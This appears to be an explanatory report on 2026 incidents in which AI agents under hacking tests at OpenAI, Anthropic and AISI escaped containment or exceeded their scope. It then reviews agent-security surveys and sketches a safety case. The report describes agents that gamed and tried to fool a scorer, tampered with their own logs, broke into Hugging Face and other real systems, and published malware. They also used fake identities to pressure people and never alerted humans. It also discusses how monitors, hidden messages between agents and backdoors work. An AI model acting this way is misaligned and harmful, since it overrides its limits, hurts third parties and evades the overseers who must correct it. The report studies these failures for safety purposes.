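Splitting the accounting firm's agent in two protects against hostile emails, but not against an agent that decides by itself to use an administrator's password. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, the UK's testing institute, all reported agents that had done something similar to other people's systems. All three were testing how well models can hack and had told the agents to attack test targets, but some also attacked real companies and people.

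### Warning signs at OpenAI

The largest case began with small problems in training. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't access. It kept looking for a workaround and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach the internet through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Four days later, an agent that was missing a protein database left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload the file. More agents found such notes, added their own, and began using the store as a message board, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

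By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and around then an internal team noticed the agents' messages and the forbidden access. A month later, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to the test and saw that agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other, but advised that the test didn't need to stop.

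On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and took it down. This time staff discovered the takeover, replaced the store with a clean copy and blocked the flaw. They restarted the tests on 7 July, although the agents still had the same reasons to look for another way out. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see how significant the message board was.

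### Impossible tasks and 1,200 agents

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each meant to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of those that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some ExploitGym flaws can't be exploited. In OpenAI's tests, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

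Most of what outsiders know about those discussions comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They traced the main message board to one agent with an impossible task. On the evening of 8 July, this agent concluded that its assigned flaw could never reveal the flag, noticed that other agents were using Artifactory, and left a short request for ideas. Six hours later, 76 agents had posted almost 2,000 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

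Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without exploiting anything. OpenAI checked only the flag, so they could have just submitted it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes an AI judge that also examines the method, and wrongly assumed that OpenAI was using one. They spent the next few days trying to fool this judge. Agents also interfered with the records of their own actions, although METR found only small tests of this.

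The agents divided up the work. One had a large budget left and at times gave out about a tenth of all assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might produce useful information for the group. METR thinks the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

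The agents targeted Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because it might have records of earlier ExploitGym runs. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to disclose internal files, including more credentials. Hundreds of agents stopped working on other projects to join the attack. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on the company's servers.

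The agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face's users. They gained full control of at least one underlying machine and administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of machines that the company manages together. They also took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI says less than 13 hours passed between the first command and high-level access across several clusters. During the attack, agents also broke into a system run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base.

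About 700 agents took part. Many recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds, but few held back. One decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulation of a real person, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. A more typical agent noted that the attack was outside its task and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

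Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why. The next day, Hugging Face locked out the rest.

### Eight days without an alarm

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected.

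OpenAI found out because agents also attacked its own systems. On 19 July they took control of part of its research infrastructure and set off an alert. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July the two companies established that the attacks were connected. That was nine days after the first break-in and more than three weeks after staff decided not to stop the June test. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and reported no effect on its customers' data.

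OpenAI has since expanded a system that monitors models' written reasoning. The company says this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But staff had received a relevant alert in June and let the test continue, so an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

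The order of events is well established, since OpenAI and METR reconstructed it from overlapping records. The agents' motives are less certain. METR's team had about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them extremely long, and gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators found no case of it lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them.

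### Anthropic's supposedly offline tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic described the findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each incident, a model had to find a flag on a fictional network built by Irregular. According to the model's instructions, the network was a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

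Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. In four runs it attacked that company, taking credentials and accessing a database with several hundred rows of real data. Each time, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's employees to install a piece of software that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious program with that name and published it on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. The program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. Early on, the model had written that publishing the program on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded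 that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026.

An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abort its task. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

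Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend). It based this largely on the models' statements that they were in a simulation. It then reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model mention possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 shown the same computer output without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

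Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been due to chance, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the episode.

### AISI's test with open internet access

Anthropic points out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, whereas Anthropic's models had it by accident. AISI wanted to measure what agents could do with the resources of a real attacker. It ran seven models on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July.

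In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. It also sent people files and messages meant to make them or their AI coding tools run harmful programs. The maintainer refused the code, and another person who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it.

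On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. By then, agents had left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents had found and used them. Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, but the models are hard to compare because an agent that found another's instructions started with an advantage.

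Nobody had told the agents not to manipulate people, and it had not been clear to AISI that models with safety training needed such an instruction. AISI could not say for certain when the main agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test, and its early analysis was mixed. AISI had also seen only a few events under very specific conditions, so these don't show how often agents would behave this way elsewhere.

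### How the three records compare

| Record | Goal given | Safeguards switched off | Boundary crossed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exploit an assigned flaw and submit the flag | Filters against dangerous hacking, and the instructions and action reviews used in products | Agents broke out of a restricted environment, partly through unknown flaws | Break-ins at Hugging Face and a Modal customer's system, and damage to OpenAI's research infrastructure |
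| Anthropic, first three incidents | Find a flag on a fictional network | Filters and monitoring against misuse | Agents used a connection that should have been closed, then broke into real systems | Unauthorised access to three organisations, and a malicious program on 15 systems |
| AISI | Solve a simulated network | Filters against misuse | Agents used permitted internet access for attacks outside the exercise | None found: people rejected the malicious code |

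Only OpenAI's agents had to break through technical barriers to reach the internet. In Anthropic's and AISI's tests, the internet was already reachable, so those incidents provide little evidence about whether the models could have escaped a closed environment and more about what they do once they have access.

The missing safeguards were mostly separate programs that block dangerous requests or actions. Anthropic's models still had their usual safety training, and GPT-5.6 Sol was a publicly released model running without its filters. No one had deliberately trained these models to ignore ethical limits.

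### How pursuing a score can lead to an attack

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The scoring program may check only the result, so a model can get a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. Researchers call this reward hacking.

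Suppose a correct answer earns one point. Honest work produces one with probability *p*, and a shortcut does so with probability *h*. If the developers detect the shortcut with probability *d* and then deduct *c* points, the shortcut's average score is *h* − *dc*. Training will tend to favour it when

*h* − *dc* > *p*.

Impossible tasks can teach a model to cheat even when cheating usually fails. On a normal task, honest work might succeed 80% of the time and a shortcut 30%, so honest work is the better strategy even if nobody checks. On an impossible task, honest work never succeeds, so the shortcut is worth trying unless the expected penalty outweighs the reward. If a success earns one point and developers catch one shortcut in ten, the penalty has to be more than three points.

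OpenAI found that this had happened in training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software by sending inputs to a hidden copy and studying the outputs. Instead, it found a way to reach the hidden copy and submitted that. Another had to set the time on a social media post, but the website had no such setting, so the agent took administrator control of its own computer and changed the time from there. The model received a reward in such cases. Attempts to probe and exploit its surroundings became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

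The ExploitGym agents were being tested rather than trained, so a higher score would not have changed them. They were probably acting on habits from earlier training. An agent with an impossible task looked for another way to pass and found the package store. The store gave access to other agents and the internet, and Hugging Face seemed likely to have useful information. An agent could take all of these steps without wanting to harm Hugging Face.

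OpenAI's report mainly describes agents searching for solutions to the tasks. METR and Redwood instead say that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, as quoted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). METR had AI agents classify 100 participants that joined in the busiest hour. They labelled about 60 as mainly wanting to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 as mainly wanting solutions or records of other runs. These labels are rough, but if they are broadly right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

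Some agents gave up their own chances to help others, which the pursuit of a score doesn't easily explain. OpenAI says this happened because it had trained its models with an official tool for working together, and they applied the same behaviour to strangers on the message board. METR did not study the training, so no outsider has tested this explanation.

### How cheating spreads among agents

An agent that sees others cheat may become more willing to cheat itself. At least one of OpenAI's agents gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue the attack.

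Agents also pressured one another. One agent, which still had a very large budget left, hesitated to end its run early for an experiment on the scorer. Others told it to go ahead, and it decided that the sacrifice was rational. METR could not determine how the experiment turned out.

The attack may also have grown rapidly partly because agents followed each other's example. The share of agents on the message board taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal its files. But that agent had also given the others a method that worked, and METR's data can't separate the effect of its example from the effect of having the method.

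Either effect would be a problem for companies that run agents in teams. If the accounting firm stops its mail agent from taking a shortcut, the website agent may still copy the shortcut from a shared log. Testing each agent separately would miss this.

### The dispute over the cause

Each of the three records involves poor containment, a difficult or faulty task, and a model that attacked without being told to. People disagree about which of these factors mattered most.

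Weak containment is easiest to blame for Anthropic's incidents, which the company believes would not have happened if the test networks had been offline as intended. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) argues more generally that a test environment is part of the security boundary, so testing a dangerous agent also tests the environment around it. At OpenAI, supposedly isolated agents could communicate and escape through one shared store. But OpenAI's environment did have barriers, and the agents used previously unknown flaws to get past them. Stronger barriers would have limited the damage, but weak containment doesn't explain why so many agents were trying to get out.

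Faulty tasks partly explain this behavior. The unsolved ExploitGym tasks dominated the message board, and agents were more likely to join it when they had longer to work. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. In other runs, agents had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly and still acted outside it. Ordinary users also ask for impossible things. If the office agent can't fix the invoice download within its permissions, it should say so, whether or not the request was reasonable.

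The best evidence that the models' judgement matters comes from a test in which Anthropic gave different models the same task and containment. The test simulated the Mythos 5 incident, and the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models first wrote, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate against real targets could be lower.

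Anthropic could not find a single cause in Mythos 5's training. Biased reasoning did not become more common as reinforcement learning went on, which is some evidence that the training tasks did not directly reward it. OpenAI found clearer evidence that training had rewarded cheating, so the same kind of behaviour may have different causes at different companies.

Fixing the tasks and the containment would probably have prevented most of the harm in 2026, but it would not have fixed the models themselves. AISI's record is the strongest evidence of this. The agents had permission to use the internet, and some had a solvable task, yet they tried to deceive and attack real people, whether or not they knew those people were real.

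### Containing tests of dangerous abilities

Developers still need to test hacking ability with the filters off, because otherwise they would mostly be measuring the filters. Siddik recommends that testers state the goal and the permitted targets, list every tool, credential and route out of the test environment, and check those routes before a run begins. Siddik also recommends that they keep independent records and decide in advance who can pause the test and who will notify victims. Anthropic could have found its open connection with a simple check of the routes out.

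OpenAI now runs risky tests in virtual machines with two separate layers of network restrictions, so that one failure should not allow internet access. If staff receive a severe alert and can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. That rule addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly than another sandbox would. AISI is adding monitoring during its tests and checking that each task has a permitted solution.

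Tighter containment makes tests less realistic. Real attackers can download tools and look things up, so an agent without internet access may score lower than it would in a real attack. Copies of websites can replace some of what it needs, but a model that has learned to expect such copies may mistake a real company for a simulated one, as the Claude models did. Telling the model exactly which systems it may attack should reduce this confusion. None of the instructions in Anthropic's incidents did this. But OpenAI's agents broke clear instructions to use only the assigned flaw, so instructions can't replace containment.

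### A warning, or a product of unusual tests?

Some researchers regard these incidents as a warning about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably stop or correct AI systems. OpenAI's agents formed a large organisation that nobody had planned, passed projects on when individual runs ended, and kept going for days without a human noticing. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found signing keys and code left behind by an earlier group that had been stopped, and used them to regain administrator access.

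There are also good reasons to think the incidents arose from unusual conditions. The agents had orders to hack, no filters and, at OpenAI, far more time to work than customers' agents normally get. They pursued the tasks they had been given, and neither METR nor Anthropic reported any plan by the agents to gain lasting power. OpenAI's agents wrote a great deal about fooling the scorer but very little about hiding from people. In early experiments, OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software from its products. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

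A hundredfold reduction may not be enough when many agents are running. One per cent of the 700 attackers would still be seven, and a single agent found both the credentials and the method that first exposed Hugging Face's internal files. OpenAI also measured the reduction on the test that had just gone wrong, so the figure may not hold for other tasks. And developers routinely run their newest and most capable agents internally without all the safeguards they give customers.

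The evidence shows that the agents could do serious damage without wanting control, and it doesn't show that they wanted it. Whether similar agents would deliberately hide from people or resist being shut down remains open, since METR's investigation did not cover how they would behave in other circumstances. The accounting firm's agent would have more safeguards than OpenAI's agents and no orders to hack, but it would already have a working credential and an internet connection, which OpenAI's agents had to break rules to get.

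## Which concerns and gaps recur across research reviews

Reviews of agent security that cover research up to the end of 2025 had already warned of several features of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: failures that spread between agents, people's inability to keep up with what agents do, and actions that nobody can reverse. But they mostly assumed that an attacker would cause these problems. The reviews also rely on many of the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

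### How the authors chose their sources

In a systematic review, reviewers follow a fixed search procedure and report it so that others can repeat it. Under PRISMA, the usual reporting standard, they state where they searched, which terms they used and how many papers they rejected at each step. In a narrative review, reviewers pick the papers they consider important.

For *Securing Agentic AI with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, Metin, Karaca and colleagues (2026) followed the PRISMA guidelines for systematic reviews. They found 337 records in August 2025, removed 134 duplicates, rejected 151 papers on their titles and abstracts, and rejected 22 more after reading them, which left 30. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) ran a larger search for *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, narrowing 743 records to 85 papers. The survey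 by Lazer and colleagues and *Agentic AI Security* by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) are broader, narrative reviews.

| Review | Scope | Sources | How the authors chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metin and colleagues | Attacks on agents and defences, mapped onto a NIST cybersecurity framework | 30 peer-reviewed papers, all from 2024 and 2025 | PRISMA search of three databases, with the full search terms |
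| Hossain and colleagues | Vulnerabilities, sorted by the part of the agent they affect | 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 | PRISMA search of six databases, with examples of the search terms |
| Chhabra and colleagues | Threats, defences and benchmarks | 285 references | Not reported |
| Lazer and colleagues | Agents in attack and defence, their governance, and three prototypes | At least 187 references, many of them companies' web pages | Not reported |

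Most reviews in this field are narrative. Hossain and colleagues compared their work with 15 earlier surveys and judged that none had fully followed PRISMA and only one had partly followed it.

However, a systematic search doesn't guarantee careful counting. One person classified most of the review's 85 papers, and a second checked 15 of them. The two reportedly agreed on 98% of decisions about whether a paper was mainly about attacks, defences or frameworks. That figure isn't possible with one decision per paper, because 14 agreements would be 93% and 15 would be 100%. They may have made several decisions per paper, but the review doesn't say.

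### Nine concerns compared

In the table below, "yes" means the review explains how a problem arises or proposes a response to it. "Partly" means it only names the problem or covers one side of it. "Bias" means unfair treatment of people, and "deception" means deception by an agent, not by someone attacking it.

| Concern | Metin and colleagues | Hossain and colleagues | Chhabra and colleagues | Lazer and colleagues |
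|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak human oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failures that spread between agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm that cannot be undone | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opacity | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Deception | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unclear responsibility | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | No | No | Partly | Yes |
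| Bias | No | No | No | Yes |

A "no" in the table partly reflects what the reviewers looked for, so it doesn't mean that researchers consider a concern unimportant. Metin and colleagues searched for terms including "deception" and "privacy preserving", and their review covers both subjects. They didn't search for fairness or liability, and they excluded papers about using agents for security work, where most discussion of dual use would be.

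### Why responsibility is hard to assign

Suppose hidden white text in a stranger's email causes an accounting firm's AI agent to send out the firm's client list. The attacker intended the harm but may never be found. The developer knew that outsiders can hijack its model, but didn't decide what this agent could access. The firm connected the agent to both the mailbox and the client list. The employee only asked it to search for an invoice.

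People usually count as responsible for a harm if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. Here the developer could foresee the general problem but had little control over the firm's set-up. The employee started the task but had no reason to expect a theft. Everyone except the attacker can point to someone who seems more at fault, which ethicists call the problem of many hands.

Part of the difficulty is that investigators lack facts about what happened. Chhabra and colleagues describe an attacker who compromises an agent in one organisation and uses it to send plausible instructions to an agent in another, which then does the damage. Each organisation keeps its own logs under its own rules, so nobody has the whole record. Investigators may also be unable to show which input led to which action. Ordinary software can label a piece of data and follow it through a program,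 but a language model turns what it reads into internal numbers that carry no such label. Lazer and colleagues add that agents connected to databases often leave incomplete records of their queries.

Better logs would supply many of those facts, but even a perfect record of the theft wouldn't establish what each party owed the others. Someone would still have to decide whether the firm was careless to give one agent so much access, and whether the developer had warned the firm clearly enough.

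A sceptic could reply that none of this is new, since societies already decide who should have done what when a patient dies because of a faulty device, a tired nurse and a badly run ward. Several people can also each be fully to blame for their own carelessness. This reply works for the stolen client list, because the firm could have withheld the access. It is less convincing when an agent with a reasonable task finds an administrator's password and uses it, because no outsider interfered and the employee did nothing unusual. But every published incident makes it harder for a developer to claim that nobody could have foreseen such behaviour, and after those of 2026 a developer can hardly use that excuse.

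### The arguments behind the other concerns

Human oversight leaves the final decision with the person who can stop an agent only if that person understands the request, has time to consider it and is free to refuse. Chhabra and colleagues point out that attackers can manipulate the person who approves actions, or rely on a record too long for anyone to read. An employee who approves a harmful step under those conditions may take the blame for a decision they were not really able to make.

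Opacity makes this worse, because neither the employee nor an auditor can judge an action without knowing what led to it. Lazer and colleagues want agents to keep clearer records of their plans and tool calls. They also warn that attackers can use a visible chain of reasoning to find where to interfere.

Deception also undermines approval, because someone who approves a false description of an agent's actions hasn't approved what it actually does. Metin and colleagues cite work on agents that hide messages to each other in ordinary text so that overseers don't notice. Chhabra and colleagues cite an experiment in which deceptive behaviour survived standard safety training and appeared only when a trigger was present, so a short test could miss it.

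Private information can leak even when every agent follows its rules. In an example from Chhabra and colleagues, a company forbids its agents to reveal what any individual earns. An outsider asks one agent for the highest salary in a department and another for the name of the person who earns it. Neither answer breaks the rule, but together they reveal that person's salary. Keeping full logs would help catch the outsider, but the logs would also contain the private data. Lazer and colleagues see the same conflict in systems for identifying agents, where disclosing less protects privacy but makes it harder to reconstruct who did what.

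Dual use is a concern because the same request can be right or wrong depending on who makes it. Network owners routinely scan their own systems for weaknesses, but an intruder runs the same scan as the first step of a break-in. Lazer and colleagues want agents to refuse unsafe or ambiguous requests and to pass uncertain ones to a person. Refusals hinder honest users, such as the responders at Hugging Face whose requests commercial models blocked.

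Bias matters in security because agents increasingly decide whom to suspect. Lazer and colleagues describe fraud-detection agents that rely too heavily on customers' demographic traits, or whose results auditors can't validate. If an agent mistakenly freezes one group's accounts more often, that group's members are harmed by a system that protects everyone else, and they can't easily contest decisions that nobody can explain.

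Mistakes can usually be corrected later, but some harm can't be undone. The accounting firm can restore its website's code from a backup, but it can't make its clients' stolen tax records private again. Chhabra and colleagues compared 21 defences and found that only three included a way to reverse harmful actions or return the system to a safe state. Memory poisoning complicates recovery further because, as Metin and colleagues explain, a backup of the agent may contain the poisoned memory.

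Failures that spread between agents combine several of these problems. Chhabra and colleagues cite a study in which every model tested could be exploited through its trust in other agents, while fewer were vulnerable to ordinary prompt injection. The person who set up the last agent in a chain may not know the first exists, so the harm can reach people who had no say in the original risk.

### The gaps that the authors name

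The reviews largely agree about what is missing from research and governance:

- Hossain and colleagues found eight sets of test cases for agent security but no standard way of using them, so results from different studies are hard to compare. The two narrative reviews also ask for better common benchmarks.
- Most tests are short. Chhabra and colleagues want to know whether agents stay safe over long tasks with interruptions, and Metin and colleagues are concerned about agents whose goals drift as they learn or that modify themselves.
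- Few researchers test defences against attackers who know how those defences work. Chhabra and colleagues cite a study in which such attackers got past eight defences about half the time.
- Organisations can't reliably trace an action through agents that belong to different owners. Lazer and colleagues want each agent to have an identity that others can verify, but note that most systems for this have been through pilots only, without sustained attacks.
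- Controls on what agents do are less developed than filters on what they read. Hossain and colleagues found no method designed to detect an escape from a sandbox.
- Laboratory studies say little about real use. On a five-point scale, Hossain and colleagues gave their 85 papers an average of 4.1 for describing the attacker clearly, but only 2.9 for applicability to the real world.
- Test networks leave out the time people take to make decisions, according to Lazer and colleagues, so a defence that depends on approval may look faster than it is.

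Some other reported gaps result from how a review defines its terms. Hossain and colleagues list seven open problems, one of which is that no paper focuses on single agents, meaning systems without tools, stored memory or other agents. But their definition of an agent requires tools and a memory, so the missing papers would be about systems that the review excludes.

They also report that no paper covers the security of embodied agents, such as robots, but their own table lists two papers under that heading. Metin and colleagues, whose collection is much smaller, also discuss a benchmark for the misuse of robots. Some research on robots therefore exists, though there may well be little of it.

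The most striking figure in the review has a similar weakness. Hossain and colleagues count 56 papers on what agents take in, such as prompt injection, and only four on the actions agents take, a fourteenfold difference. Yet their table lists nine different references under actions, which would make the difference about sixfold. The counts also depend heavily on how reviewers classify papers. AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two well-known benchmarks, test whether planted text can make an agent misuse its tools, so they could fit either category. Metin and colleagues treat both as research on tool use and cite ten works in that section alone. Research probably does neglect actions, since Lazer and colleagues reach the same judgement without counting papers, but the fourteenfold figure is not a reliable measure of the gap.

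Hossain and colleagues count 47 papers that focus on attacks and 12 that focus on defences, a ratio of 3.9 to 1. Elsewhere they count 17 defence papers, which would lower the ratio to 2.8. Neither ratio measures how far defenders are behind, since one good defence can stop many published attacks. Hossain and colleagues suggest that attacks get more papers because anyone with access to a model can try an attack on it, while testing a defence requires a complete agent with tools and something for it to act on.

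### How much autonomy is acceptable

The reviews differ most on human approval. Hossain and colleagues rate it as the most effective of six kinds of defence, though hard to scale. Chhabra and colleagues say it can give strong guarantees but consider it unsuitable for autonomous agents because it removes the automation people wanted. Metin and colleagues call human oversight "too slow" and propose automated oversight instead, possibly with "police" agents that watch other agents and "doctor" agents that correct them.

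Lazer and colleagues find that agents work most reliably when they assist people, and that existing systems usually let agents take low-risk actions alone while a person approves anything serious and irreversible. They also cite a briefing for the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, which argues that unrestricted autonomy is unsuitable even for defending networks because defensive actions can cause disruption.

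Much of this disagreement is about how many bad actions a reviewer would catch. Suppose an action is harmful with probability *q* and would then cost *H*, a reviewer catches a share *r* of harmful actions, and each review costs *c*, including the delay. Approval is worthwhile on average if

*q* × *r* × *H* > *c*.

If one action in 10,000 would cause a loss of $500,000 and the reviewer catches half of these harmful actions, each review saves $25 on average, well above a cost of $1. If the reviewer has stopped reading the requests and catches only one harmful action in a hundred, each review saves 50 cents and isn't worth doing. The high rating from Hossain and colleagues makes sense if the reviewer is attentive and gets few requests, but a busy reviewer would justify the doubts of Metin and colleagues. None of the four research reviews gives a measured value for the share of harmful actions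 that reviewers catch.

Both sides have to account for the events at OpenAI, where staff let the test continue after an alert and none of the agents alerted a human. Those agents had no instructions to monitor each other, so a dedicated monitor might do better. But Hossain and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes.

One partial solution is to reserve human review for actions that can't be undone. An automatic monitor can pause an agent without asking anyone, because a mistaken pause usually wastes only a little time. Deleting records or sending data to a stranger is permanent, and a person can review such actions carefully if there are few of them. This works less well for an agent that defends a hospital's network, where a badly timed pause could also do lasting harm.

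### What the agreement is worth

The four reviews reach the same conclusion, but their agreement isn't strong evidence because they draw on overlapping material. Three of the four use AgentDojo, InjecAgent and AgentHarm (a benchmark of harmful requests). Metin and colleagues take their four categories from a guide by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, and the other reviews also draw on OWASP's work.

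The reviews also cite each other. Lazer and colleagues cite the survey by Chhabra and colleagues as the closest to their own on agent security. Hossain and colleagues list the same survey twice in their references, under different first authors, and their table cites it for several types of attack. For code injection, in which an attacker gets an agent to run hostile code, the table lists three papers, two of which are surveys, so the count partly reflects earlier reviewers' opinions.

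Some of the experiments behind these reviews are old or small. Lazer and colleagues rely on the GPT-3.5 test by He, Wang and colleagues to show the value of sandboxes. They also built a prototype agent that sorts security alerts and compared it with fixed rules. The agent caught every real threat and the rules caught 75%, but the test had only six alerts, four of them real threats, so the difference was one alert. They also cite a simulation in which agents completed a ransomware attack in about 25 minutes. Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks, ran the simulation.

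The shared concerns may still be valid, but the number of reviews that raise a concern is weak evidence of how serious it is. Experiments and incidents are better evidence.

### Which concerns have evidence behind them

On that measure, failures that spread between agents are among the best-supported concerns. OpenAI's agents passed stolen credentials and working attack methods to hundreds of others, and experiments such as AgentWorm show that hostile instructions can also spread. The incident in OpenAI's test is also evidence of weak human oversight. Dual use has the longest record, since criminals and states adopted tools like ARTEX and Hexstrike that automate legitimate security testing. Anthropic and the FBI describe thefts of personal data, which cause irreversible harm to privacy.

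The evidence for deception is more mixed. Mythos 5 used fake identities in AISI's test, but it may have treated the test as a fictional exercise. In the study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, agents falsely reported that they had finished tasks, but this may have been error rather than deceit. The evidence for hidden messages between agents comes from laboratory work, and OpenAI's agents wrote openly about their plans.

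The concern about opacity has some support, because METR's investigators remained unsure about the agents' motives after studying their records. The concern about unclear responsibility rests more on argument. Tracing an attack can be slow, since OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the incidents don't show that blame can't be assigned once the facts are known. Bias in AI agents used for security has the weakest support of the nine. Only Lazer and colleagues discuss it, and they give no data on how often it happens.

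The reviews cover unintended attacks least well. Chhabra and colleagues came closest, citing Anthropic experiments in which models used blackmail or corporate espionage to reach their goals. Lazer and colleagues discuss agents as an insider threat, but mainly agents that someone has compromised or misdirected. Hossain and colleagues define a sandbox escape as something attackers cause. A company that used their list to plan its tests would have checked whether an outsider could get its agents to break out, but not whether the agents would break out on their own to pass an exam.

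## What tests can and cannot show about an agent's safety

A firm can't test an agent for safety in general. It has to choose a specific claim, decide what would count against that claim, and judge how far its tests bear on it. For example, after the accounting firm splits its agent in two, one of the new agents edits the client website, and the firm wants to claim that this coding agent will not send company secrets outside. Tests can support a narrow version of that claim if the firm relies mainly on ordinary software to keep the secrets in.

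### A small safety case

A workable safety claim is that one version of the model, with a fixed set of tools and permissions, will not pass any secret on a given list to anyone outside the firm in the next three months. The list might include the website's passwords, its unpublished code and the database of client accounts.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) provide a safety case that others can use as a pattern in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. It concerns a fictional robot maker that wants an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write code for its products. Their main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm, such as a death or a loss above $10 million, over three months. They divide that allowance among different causes of harm, and attach evidence and "defeaters", which are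 reasons a claim might be false, to each sub-claim. They also compared the case with British guidance on disloyal employees and found that the case had little coverage of leaks of commercial information.

For the accounting firm, those leaks are the main concern, so its case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence the firm could gather | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach only the secrets it needs | Tests of its permissions, and a search of the code for forgotten passwords | A password in an old file that nobody searched |
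| Data can leave only by exits the firm has listed | Attempts to connect to outside addresses from inside the sandbox | A shared service that passes data on, like the package store at OpenAI |
| The agent will not send secrets through those exits | Trial runs with ordinary requests and with hostile packages | Requests or attacks unlike those in the trials |
| The firm would stop a leak before it did much harm | Drills with fake secrets | A leak that looks like normal work |
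| All of this stays true for three months | A record of every change, with tests run again | A change that nobody recorded |

The firm can use conventional tests to check what the agent can access and where it can send data. If the agent had no secrets or no way to send them out, its behaviour would hardly matter, because it couldn't leak anything. But its job requires both, since it uses a database key to test the invoice download and publishes pages that anyone can read. It could put the key in the code of a public page without making a forbidden connection.

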